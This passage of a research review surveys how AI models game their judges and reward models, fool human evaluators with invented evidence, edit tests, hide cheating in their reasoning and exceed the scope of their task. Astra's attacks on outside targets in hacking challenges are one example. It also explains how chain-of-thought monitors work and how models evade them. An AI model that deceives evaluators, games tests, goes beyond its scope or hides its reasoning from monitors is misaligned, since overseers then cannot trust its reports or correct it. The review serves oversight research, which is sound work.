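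The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistaken judgments by 14.4, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the extra mistakes.

Training made the reading model's arguments for wrong answers harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. It was more consistent after training, so consistency became a much less useful sign of a right answer. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards the invented evidence was more relevant and included convincing statistics.

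When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. They also tested a probe that detects deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on wrong programs from the models trained on the flawed signal.

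The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback than the reading results. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The study also doesn't show how experts, or people with more time, would have done.

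Later experiments found a similar pattern with models as judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a consultant convinced the judge 36% of the time before training and 52% after. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined, as it did in the first table.

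The tricks were cruder than those that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The tricks transferred to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, a model trained on right answers did much worse on new questions than on familiar ones, while a model trained on the judge's scores lost much less of its ability to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas each question may need different mathematics.

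Two plausible remedies failed. Making the model write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. When the judge instead chose between two solutions rather than assessing one, the model learned to exploit it even faster, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

### Rewarding the judge's own reasons

A *generative reward model* also usually chooses between two answers, writing a rationale before it gives its verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train other models, but they commonly train the reward model itself only on whether its verdicts match people's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model trained this way can learn to reach the right verdicts for poor reasons.

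In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B. Response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because it had a heading describing it as under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled its options clearly. o3-mini never checked the length and matched none of the expert's four points, while the larger o3 matched three.

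Wang and colleagues train judges on a reward that takes both the verdict and the reasons into account:

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale score is a measure called average precision:

rationale score = (1/*H*) × Σₖ *P*(*k*) *m*(*k*)

*H* is the number of points the expert made. *m*(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*k*) is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the expert's points, so a single vague reason cannot earn credit for several. With the expert's four points about the advertisements, the scores would be:

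| Verdict | Judge's reasons that match | Rationale score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | None (as with o3-mini) | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right | 3rd, 4th and 5th | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 0.75 | 0 |

Training on verdicts alone would give the first three judgments the same reward. In the experiments, verdict-only training reduced the share of experts' points that a judge's rationale matched from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell almost to zero with the combined reward.

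The verdicts also improved. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% when trained with the combined reward and 70.0% when trained on verdicts alone. When Wang and colleagues used a larger pair of judges to train another model, the combined reward raised that model's creative-writing score from 62 to 69. The gain on hard general prompts was two points, which could be chance.

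Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that hides its aims during training, but a judge that favors emoji may not be hiding anything. The judge's reasons can also differ from the expert's without being bad, since people often disagree about reasons too. Even reasons that match the expert's may not support the verdict. Someone could accept all four points about the advertisements and still choose A because they think the missing message matters most.

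Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a second model decides that its rationale captures the main reasons in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. They first compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored almost the same on standard tests. On one of those tests, 59% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had rationales that failed the comparison with the reference, against 40% of Qwen3-14B's. They then used each judge to train a model. Each judge gave its model higher scores as training went on, but the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse at its tasks, while the other kept improving.

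Across the reward models tested, the share of judgments with both a right verdict and a matching rationale correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the models they trained, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. These correlations come from only about seven reward models, several of them variants of one another. With 14-billion-parameter judges, a reward for both verdicts and rationales raised the trained model's average score to 61.7, from 59.4 with a reward for verdicts alone.

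Using the references as the standard of comparison gives them more authority than they have. For most of the training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference after seeing the correct verdict, and only one dataset had human reviews for it to combine. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the benchmark, where it had the lowest rate of mismatched rationales, as one might expect when a model is compared with its own explanations. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a valid rationale may differ from the reference, but think this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail the comparison.

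### Scoring reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid reference explanations altogether, though they still need to know the right verdict. Their method, DECERT, scores a rationale on three questions:

- *Soundness*: does the evidence support each claim, and does each inference follow?
- *Coverage*: does the rationale address the important differences between the two responses? A model lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
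- *Decision support*: are the verified claims enough to settle the verdict?

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another. A right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. When every sampled judgment reaches the right verdict, the method trains the judge to prefer the best rationale to the worst.

Decision support helps show whether an argument could support either verdict. The developers fix the weight of each criterion in advance and count any criterion the rationale leaves open as going against the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale shows that A is better on the first two and doesn't mention the others. The worst case for A is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, on a scale from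 −1 to 1. A still wins, so the rationale is sufficient. If the rationale had covered only correctness, the worst case would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the omitted criteria could reverse the verdict.

No rationale can have a positive worst case for both A and B. Fixing the weights also prevents the kind of shift seen in the hiring experiments, where people decided which qualification mattered after learning who had it. But using a single set of weights for all general questions is crude, and someone has to justify the weights chosen.

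Compared with training on verdicts alone, DECERT raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, from 63.3% to 67.0% for a Llama model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for a Qwen model. The trained judges were also less sensitive to the order of the two responses, with the Llama model giving the same verdict after a swap 74% of the time, up from 61% before training. The Llama model's rationales matched human experts' points more often, although it had never trained on those points.

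A model's rationales can improve without its verdicts depending on them more. Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it, then checked whether the rationale changed too. DECERT raised how often the Llama model's rationale reflected the edit from 64.5% to 88.9%. This shows that the rationale depends more on the evidence, but the model could still reach its verdict from the evidence without using the rationale, or from something else. Sun and colleagues say they have not shown that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

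Wang and colleagues found clearer evidence that training can separate a judge's verdict from its stated reasons. When they rewarded a judge only for its rationale, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the rationale score by the verdict score stopped this, but it still rewards a judge for getting both right even if the rationale didn't lead to the verdict. A judge could pick B because of its emoji, list the expert's points and receive full marks.

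### Reasons written for a known answer

Gemini 3 Pro's references are an example of a common practice. Developers often have many questions with good answers but few examples of the reasoning that connects them, so they show a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning. They then train a second model on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that the second model will have to reason without the answer the first model could see.

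They measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways. *Lexical anchoring* is the extent to which distinctive words from the answer appear in the reasoning. *Trajectory anchoring* is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about its next token, averaged over the reasoning:

trajectory anchoring = average over *t* of [*H*(next token | *Q*, *R*₍before *t*₎) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R*₍before *t*₎)]

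*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Q* is the question, *A* is the answer and *R* is the reasoning. *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier it is to predict the answer after reading the reasoning. Good reasoning should score fairly high on this third measure, because it leads to the answer.

They compared four ways of writing the reasoning. The scores below are scaled against reference texts, so that reasoning written without seeing the answer scores near the low end and a copy of the answer scores near the high end.

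| Instructions to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few words that gave it away but made the answer's influence on the writing stronger. An overseer who looked only for words from the answer would have thought the instruction had helped. Peng and colleagues compare the model to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. The analogy is speculative, since they measured uncertainty about tokens and did not observe the model checking for forbidden words.

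The outline worked better. It lists steps such as planning, inference and evaluation, and describes what to do in each without giving results, for instance "calculate the ratio" instead of the ratio itself. The model then expands the outline into full reasoning. The answer stays visible throughout, so this method reduces the answer's influence on the reasoning but cannot eliminate it.

Training on reasoning produced by the first method cut Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 33.3%. The score fell to 40.0% when the reasoning was produced with outlines, and to 44.2% when a specially trained model wrote the outlines. Much of the loss probably came from the training questions, which contained little comparable mathematics. All of the methods used the same questions, so the differences between their scores are better evidence of the methods' effects. Peng and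 colleagues think that reasoning written towards a known answer teaches a confident, linear style with little exploration, which fails when the model has to find the answer itself.

### Debate as a training method

If the trouble with training against a judge is that nobody points out the tricks, an opponent might help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers added a critic to the experiment with Gemini. The same model learned both roles:

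1. A solver writes a solution to the maths problem.
2. A critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those last two figures, though the 77.3% comes from a single training run. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers care more that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, and that the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth. A developer without the right answers would therefore not have to guess when to stop training.

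The critic did not have to be honest for this to work, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded for objecting. It found real gaps in the solutions, but it also quibbled over wording, put words in capital letters and insisted that errors were catastrophic.

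In early experiments without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It won almost every time, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but risked leaving too little room to explain a subtle mistake. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In that setting, letting the solver reply helped the judge and improved the solver's accuracy, even though the reply was often aggressive too.

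The DeepMind paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Their critic also learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge got worse during training, yet the solver became more accurate. This is possible because training depends on which solutions do better than others. If a critic persuades the judge to reject most correct solutions but nearly all incorrect ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average. But such a judge would be useless for deciding whether a particular solution is correct.

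The DeepMind researchers separately trained a critic using the right answers. It learned reasonably well when its task was to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognise many of the errors but had difficulty persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. Either problem would limit how much debate can help.

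It is also unclear how much the arguments matter. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that explicit refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. It also suggests that including both sides in training discourages a model from exploiting the judge, so debate might help even if the judge does not follow the exchange closely.

Mathematics is a favourable setting because each problem has a definite answer, and the DeepMind researchers expect subjective questions to be harder for the judge. They also measured only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with bad reasoning could count as a success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used questions with checkable answers, this time about long texts, to train models in prover-estimator debate. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they describe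 the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Does training make moral arguments alike?

Training models on reasons that raters have judged might explain why different models' moral arguments sound so similar. Raters who can't check a moral verdict may reward balance, appeals to principle and a calm tone, which suit almost any dilemma. If raters at many companies reward the same qualities, the companies' models would come to sound alike without anyone intending it.

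The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Kasat and colleagues, for example, compared finished models, which differ in data, size and training. Some of the similarity could also come from the questions, since Henselmans and colleagues used only ambiguous dilemmas and models might argue in more varied ways about clearer ones. Training on text from other models could also be a cause, because it can remove unusual examples even if nobody judges the reasons.

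*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer to a test because its researchers trained a model themselves. The model argued about moral dilemmas, then compared its own arguments in pairs on several aspects of quality, and the results of this tournament became its reward. The researchers tracked the style of its language during training, in case the reward favoured arguments for how they sound, and tested its moral judgment on separate benchmarks. They found that training can make a model more consistent without improving the judgment that consistency is supposed to indicate. They describe the trained model as decisive but pliable, so an overseer who takes decisiveness as a sign of settled reasons could be misled.

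That experiment shows how rewarding moral arguments can change one model, but it doesn't show why commercial models became similar. A more direct test would start with several different models and train one copy of each on judged arguments and another on verdicts alone. If the copies trained on arguments became more alike than the copies trained on verdicts, that would be some causal evidence for the explanation.

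## Reading a model's reasons to supervise its conduct

While raters read a model's reasons to score its answer, a *monitor* reads them to find out what the model is doing, especially whether it is doing something its developer or user would forbid. Most monitors are also models. One researcher pointed out in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that AI agents now generate too much activity for people to realistically watch without more AI.

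### What reaches the monitor

Imagine a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests. It can't find the bug, so it changes the number that one of the tests expects. An overseer might get any of three texts:

| Text | What it might contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | "Still 41, test wants 42. Can't find it. Could just make the test expect 41." | Anything the model computed without writing it down |
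| Summary | "Looked into a failing test and considered ways to resolve it." | The exact wording, the false starts, often the order of the steps |
| Final justification | "I corrected an outdated test. All tests now pass." | The failed search for the bug, and the real reason for the edit |

The overseer may also see the agent's actions. The edited file would show the changed number, but an agent that sincerely believed the test was out of date would have made the same edit.

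Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read their own models' full chains of thought but give customers at most a summary, partly to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning and partly because it can contain sensitive information. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the hidden reasoning is more detailed than the summaries. The order of the steps can matter as much as the detail, because an overseer may need to see whether the model stated its answer before deriving it. A summary that rearranged the reasoning into premises and a conclusion would hide that.

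Models also have much more control over their justifications than over their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 study done with OpenAI, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues gave models instructions about what to write, such as discussing genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 61.9% of the time in its final output and 2.7% in its reasoning.

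However, the justification in a model's final answer is not always the least informative text it produces. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion influenced the answers, but the chain of thought often gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the earlier planted-hint experiments on open-weight models, the chain of thought usually revealed the hint's influence more openly than the final answer did.

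### Incriminating and respectable reasons

If the coding agent writes that it could just make the test expect 41, the monitor has learned a lot, because an agent that intends to fix the bug seldom writes that. If the agent writes that the test is out of date, the monitor has learned little, because honest and dishonest agents both write such things. Two likelihood ratios express the difference:

ratio for a stated plan = P(plan | cheats) / P(plan | doesn't cheat)

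ratio for a respectable reason = P(no plan | cheats) / P(no plan | doesn't cheat)

Suppose that the agent cheats in 10% of runs, that every chain of thought contains either a plan to cheat or a respectable reason, and that 0.5% of honest runs read like a plan to cheat. What the monitor learns then depends on how often the agent writes down its plan when it cheats.

| Cheating runs that state the plan | Ratio, stated plan | Chance of cheating after a plan | Ratio, respectable reason | Chance of cheating after a respectable reason |
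|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 96% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 40% | 80 | 90% | 0.60 | 6% |
| 5% | 10 | 53% | 0.95 | 9.6% |

In the middle row, a stated plan to cheat raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 90%, while a respectable reason lowers it only to 6%. This asymmetry almost disappears in the first row, because when a model nearly always writes down its plans, the absence of one is also strong evidence that it isn't cheating. In the last row, a respectable reason is almost no evidence against cheating, and a model could cheat in nearly a tenth of its runs even though its monitor finds no plans.

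Reading the reasoning does help in practice. In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that saw a model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, confirms this on the same set of tests. It explains that a model that deliberately does poor work may produce the same actions as one that makes an honest mistake. The advantage of monitors that saw the chain of thought also grew with the length of the reasoning.

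Incriminating passages in a model's reasoning can still mislead overseers. In a test that set programming tasks with no legitimate solution, the monitor wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating in some runs because the model's reasoning mentioned hacks it had tried and then reversed. A model that considers cheating and decides against it will write some of the same sentences as one that cheats. As models consider bad options more freely in writing, the 0.5% in the example rises and a stated plan becomes weaker evidence.

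There is more evidence that respectable reasons are weak reassurance. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models in environments that rewarded cheating. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that the models learned to cheat but in most cases almost never wrote that they were doing so, which matches the last row of the table or is worse. On the impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularization, whereas Sol had more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this change is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning and is not necessarily deliberate concealment, but Astra's description would mislead a monitor in either case.

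A model can also reason acceptably and then produce an output that doesn't match its reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that silently override the task they were given, and sorts 5,640 chains of thought that three models wrote before producing summaries. In one category, the summary departs from the task and the reasoning shows the override. In another, the reasoning complies with the task but the summary still departs from it. A monitor that read only the reasoning could catch the first kind but would miss the second, even if the two summaries were identical.

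### When the model needs to write

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that a chain of thought can leave things out and still reveal a model's misconduct. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model needs for hard tasks, rather than as a report on its thinking. If a plan is too complicated for the model to work out without writing, a monitor has a good chance of seeing it.

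METR tested this with a harder version of the planted-hint experiment. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, plus a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. METR measured how often a model could solve each clue without a chain of thought, and counted the clue as requiring one if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

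The models often didn't mention that they were using a clue, even a complicated one, but they nearly always wrote out the steps of solving it. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found three in which a model plausibly did neither. In the other runs, a reader would have seen signs of the clue even without an admission, such as the model counting Latin letters in the middle of a geometry problem.

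METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the model used a clue by about 26 (0.993 / 0.038), while a clearance divides them by about 137 (0.962 / 0.007), so clearances were stronger evidence than flags here. o3 still caught 99% when the models could use the clue without writing out any reasoning.

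These figures come from favourable conditions. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the questions were harder in the runs with clues than in those without, which may have helped the detector. The use of mathematics probably helped too, because a model that skips the derivation of a hard answer leaves an obvious gap. A model that takes its verdict on a moral dilemma from the user can fill that gap with a sound argument. METR's result supports reading chains of thought to detect elaborate schemes more than to detect subtle biases.

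Even a detector this good raises mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs involve misconduct, it would catch 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 runs without misconduct, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. This is a reason to start with a monitor that takes little compute and then examine the runs it flags more closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system like this, which starts with probes of the model's activations, then uses a model to review the run, then investigating agents, and finally people.

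### Control over the reasoning text

A model's chain of thought is more useful to a monitor if the model cannot easily make its reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI estimates a model's ability to do this by measuring *controllability*, which is how often the model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. The test pairs more than 13,000 ordinary problems with instructions to, for example, use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain keyword.

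In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% when instructed to control their reasoning. The models generally understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. One small model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

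Writing in lowercase is very different from disguising a motive, and OpenAI presented the test as an early warning. That warning came six months later, when Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's control over its reasoning text also increased during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier trend. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise that text directly, and is still investigating the cause.

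Overseers who read a model's reasons may find text that is unrelated to its answer. In one example, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer. The question tested recall, where written reasoning often matters little, so the example doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a long calculation.

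Astra's ordinary reasoning, produced without any instruction about its form, was also less revealing than Sol's. Much of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, and the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. It did not close on two of the tests, including the one with patients' opinions.

This complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misconduct as of Sol's. It may have missed more of Astra's, since Astra's reasoning reveals less. But OpenAI also found Astra's actions easier to interpret than Sol's, and many of the serious cases, such as deleting data without permission, are visible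 in the actions. So Astra probably does misbehave less in these tasks, though perhaps by less than the difference in flagged runs.

### Reasoning outside the text

METR's argument holds only if hard tasks require written reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why they usually do. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, called its depth, and has to write down intermediate results to go further. A model that could do more in each step would need to write less.

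In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), identified the technique as "recurrent depth". A model of this kind passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so it does more computation without writing more text.

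TechCrunch wrote that Astra's use of the technique was reportedly limited, and critics worried mainly about what might follow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that models would eventually do all or almost all of their reasoning internally. OpenAI disputed The Information's report, according to Axios, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. The system card does not attribute any of the increase in controllability to changes in architecture.

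The trend doesn't depend on who is right about recurrent depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing, but so does lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. Developers pursue lower perplexity anyway because it makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase controllability. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

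When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with its reasoning switched off, the results suggested that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. Many of METR's clues that required written reasoning in 2025 might no longer require it. OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra to customers with its reasoning switched off, but the model could still write very little when its reasoning is on.

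Training might reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The quantity they reward is mutual information, which for a given prompt is

*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*)

where *R* is the reasoning, *Y* is the output and *H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for anchoring. The reward is high when someone who reads the reasoning can predict the output much better than someone who hasn't. It doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. In three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, because of compression, training against a monitor or training on synthetic documents, monitorability improved every time.

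This should help most with empty or irrelevant reasoning, like the sunlit desk. It may help less with rationalization, because a one-sided argument written to justify a conclusion the model has already reached predicts that conclusion very well. For example, an agent that writes "The test is out of date" is very likely about to edit the test.

### Rules cited and rules followed

Some developers train models to reason from written rules, which gives an overseer something more definite to check. In OpenAI's method, *deliberative alignment*, a strong reasoning model first receives a request and the relevant safety policies. It writes a chain of thought that applies the policies, then a response. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers then fine-tune a model on these examples so that it learns to identify the relevant policies and reason from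 them itself. Anthropic also trains Claude on a set of written principles it calls a constitution.

A fixed policy limits which reasons a model can give, much as committing to hiring criteria in advance limited the participants in *Constructed Criteria*. An overseer can check whether the model has quoted a rule correctly. But policies contain general principles that, like Llewellyn's canons, can support opposite conclusions. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners they should never mix. A model could cite a rule against explaining how to make toxic gas and refuse, or cite a rule in favour of safety information and answer. The overseer still has to judge which rule fits the case.

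The training examples also show a model two behaviors to imitate: citing policy and responding as the policy requires. The two nearly always appear together, so, as in the facsimile problem, a model could learn to imitate both without the policy reasoning it states producing its response.

A model's stated reasons sometimes visibly contradict its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) studies guardrails, which are models that screen text for safety, and defines two kinds of gap between rationale and verdict. In *under-enforcement*, the rationale identifies a policy violation but the verdict is "safe". In *over-enforcement*, the rationale describes a permitted request but the verdict is "unsafe". The method scores how well the rationale supports the verdict and reports a gap when the score falls below a threshold. An overseer can find such failures in a single transcript, but the check will pass any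 rationale that the model has fitted closely to a verdict it was already likely to give.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) looked for that problem in models' safety decisions. Parts of the reasoning appeared deliberative, yet the model often remained strongly biased toward its initial decision. If a model first mentions a rule after it has begun to lean toward refusing, the rule may do little more than supply the wording of the refusal. The rule could also have caused that leaning, if training had built it into the model's first reaction. It would then have decided the case, though not through the written argument.

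Changing a rule gives overseers better evidence of its effect on a model than reading what the model writes about it. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The wording of the rule clearly affected what Astra did. In a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to violations, Astra discussed the scope of the challenge in its reasoning every time, and often went outside it anyway. The presence of that discussion therefore can't help a monitor tell the obedient runs from the others. Astra's reasoning also frequently included the possibility that the environment was simulated, so Astra might act differently where the targets are real.

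*Whose Alignment?* (2026) proposes ignoring a model's stated reasons and inferring its policy from its decisions. Its method, CALM, estimates from many cases how much weight the model gives each cue, then compares those weights with the ones an organisation wants. For example, a lender's model might cite income and repayment history in every explanation, as the lender requires, while its decisions mostly followed the applicant's postcode. An audit of the explanations would miss this, but CALM would detect it. CALM would also clear a model that weighed the cues correctly but explained itself badly. However, the method needs a large number of decisions and describes a tendency across them, so an applicant who wanted to know why the model had rejected their loan would still have only the model's explanation.

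## Tests of whether a reason is tied to its verdict

Unlike CALM, other tests start from a model's explanation. Most change something, such as the question, the facts of the case or the reasoning text, and check whether the verdict changes as the stated reason implies. Anyone who can question a model can run most of these tests, but editing its reasoning requires access to the full chain of thought.

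### Asking both ways and scoring the reasons

A reversal audit uses pairs of questions to which a consistent model must give opposite answers, such as whether the nurse should report her friend's error and whether she should keep quiet about it. The auditor asks the two questions in separate conversations. Raters then score each rationale without seeing the other rationale in the pair. Published contradiction rates show how often verdicts conflict, and the raters' scores would also show whether a reader could have noticed a problem from the reasons.

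In a hypothetical audit, a model answers 200 pairs and contradicts itself in 26. Raters pass 90% of the rationales from consistent pairs and 85% of those from contradictory ones.

| | Rationales | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pairs | 348 | 313 | 35 |
| Contradictory pairs | 52 | 44 | 8 |

Rationales from consistent pairs pass 90% of the time and those from contradictory pairs pass 85% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 in favour of a consistent pair. Before an overseer reads a rationale, there is a 13% chance that it came from a contradictory pair. A pass lowers that to about 12%, and a failure raises it to just over 18%. On questions with right answers, at least one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so a rater who could spot every unsound argument would pass at most half of the 52 rationales from contradictory pairs, which would raise the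 ratio to at least 1.8.

Fifty-two rationales are too few to show whether the reasons carried a little information or none. The true pass rate for contradictory pairs could easily be anywhere from 75% to 95%, which would put the ratio anywhere from 1.2 to 0.95. An auditor would need many more pairs to tell the difference.

Some of the 26 contradictions may also have nothing to do with the reversal. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the same prompt, 8.3% of verdicts changed. At that rate, about 17 of the 200 pairs would disagree even if the auditor had asked the same question twice. The audit therefore needs repeated questions as a control. It also needs someone who hasn't seen the verdicts to confirm that both versions describe the same case, because a rewording that adds evidence can justify a different verdict.

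A clean result is evidence against only one kind of failure. A model still looks consistent if it gives the same wrong answer both ways round and invents reasons for it each time. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on catching errors become less powerful as models make fewer errors. They prefer to measure how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

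### Predicting the next answer

If a stated reason describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's verdict on a changed case. Researchers call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. To test for it, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicts the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If the reason is tied to the verdict, the predictions should be more accurate with the explanation.

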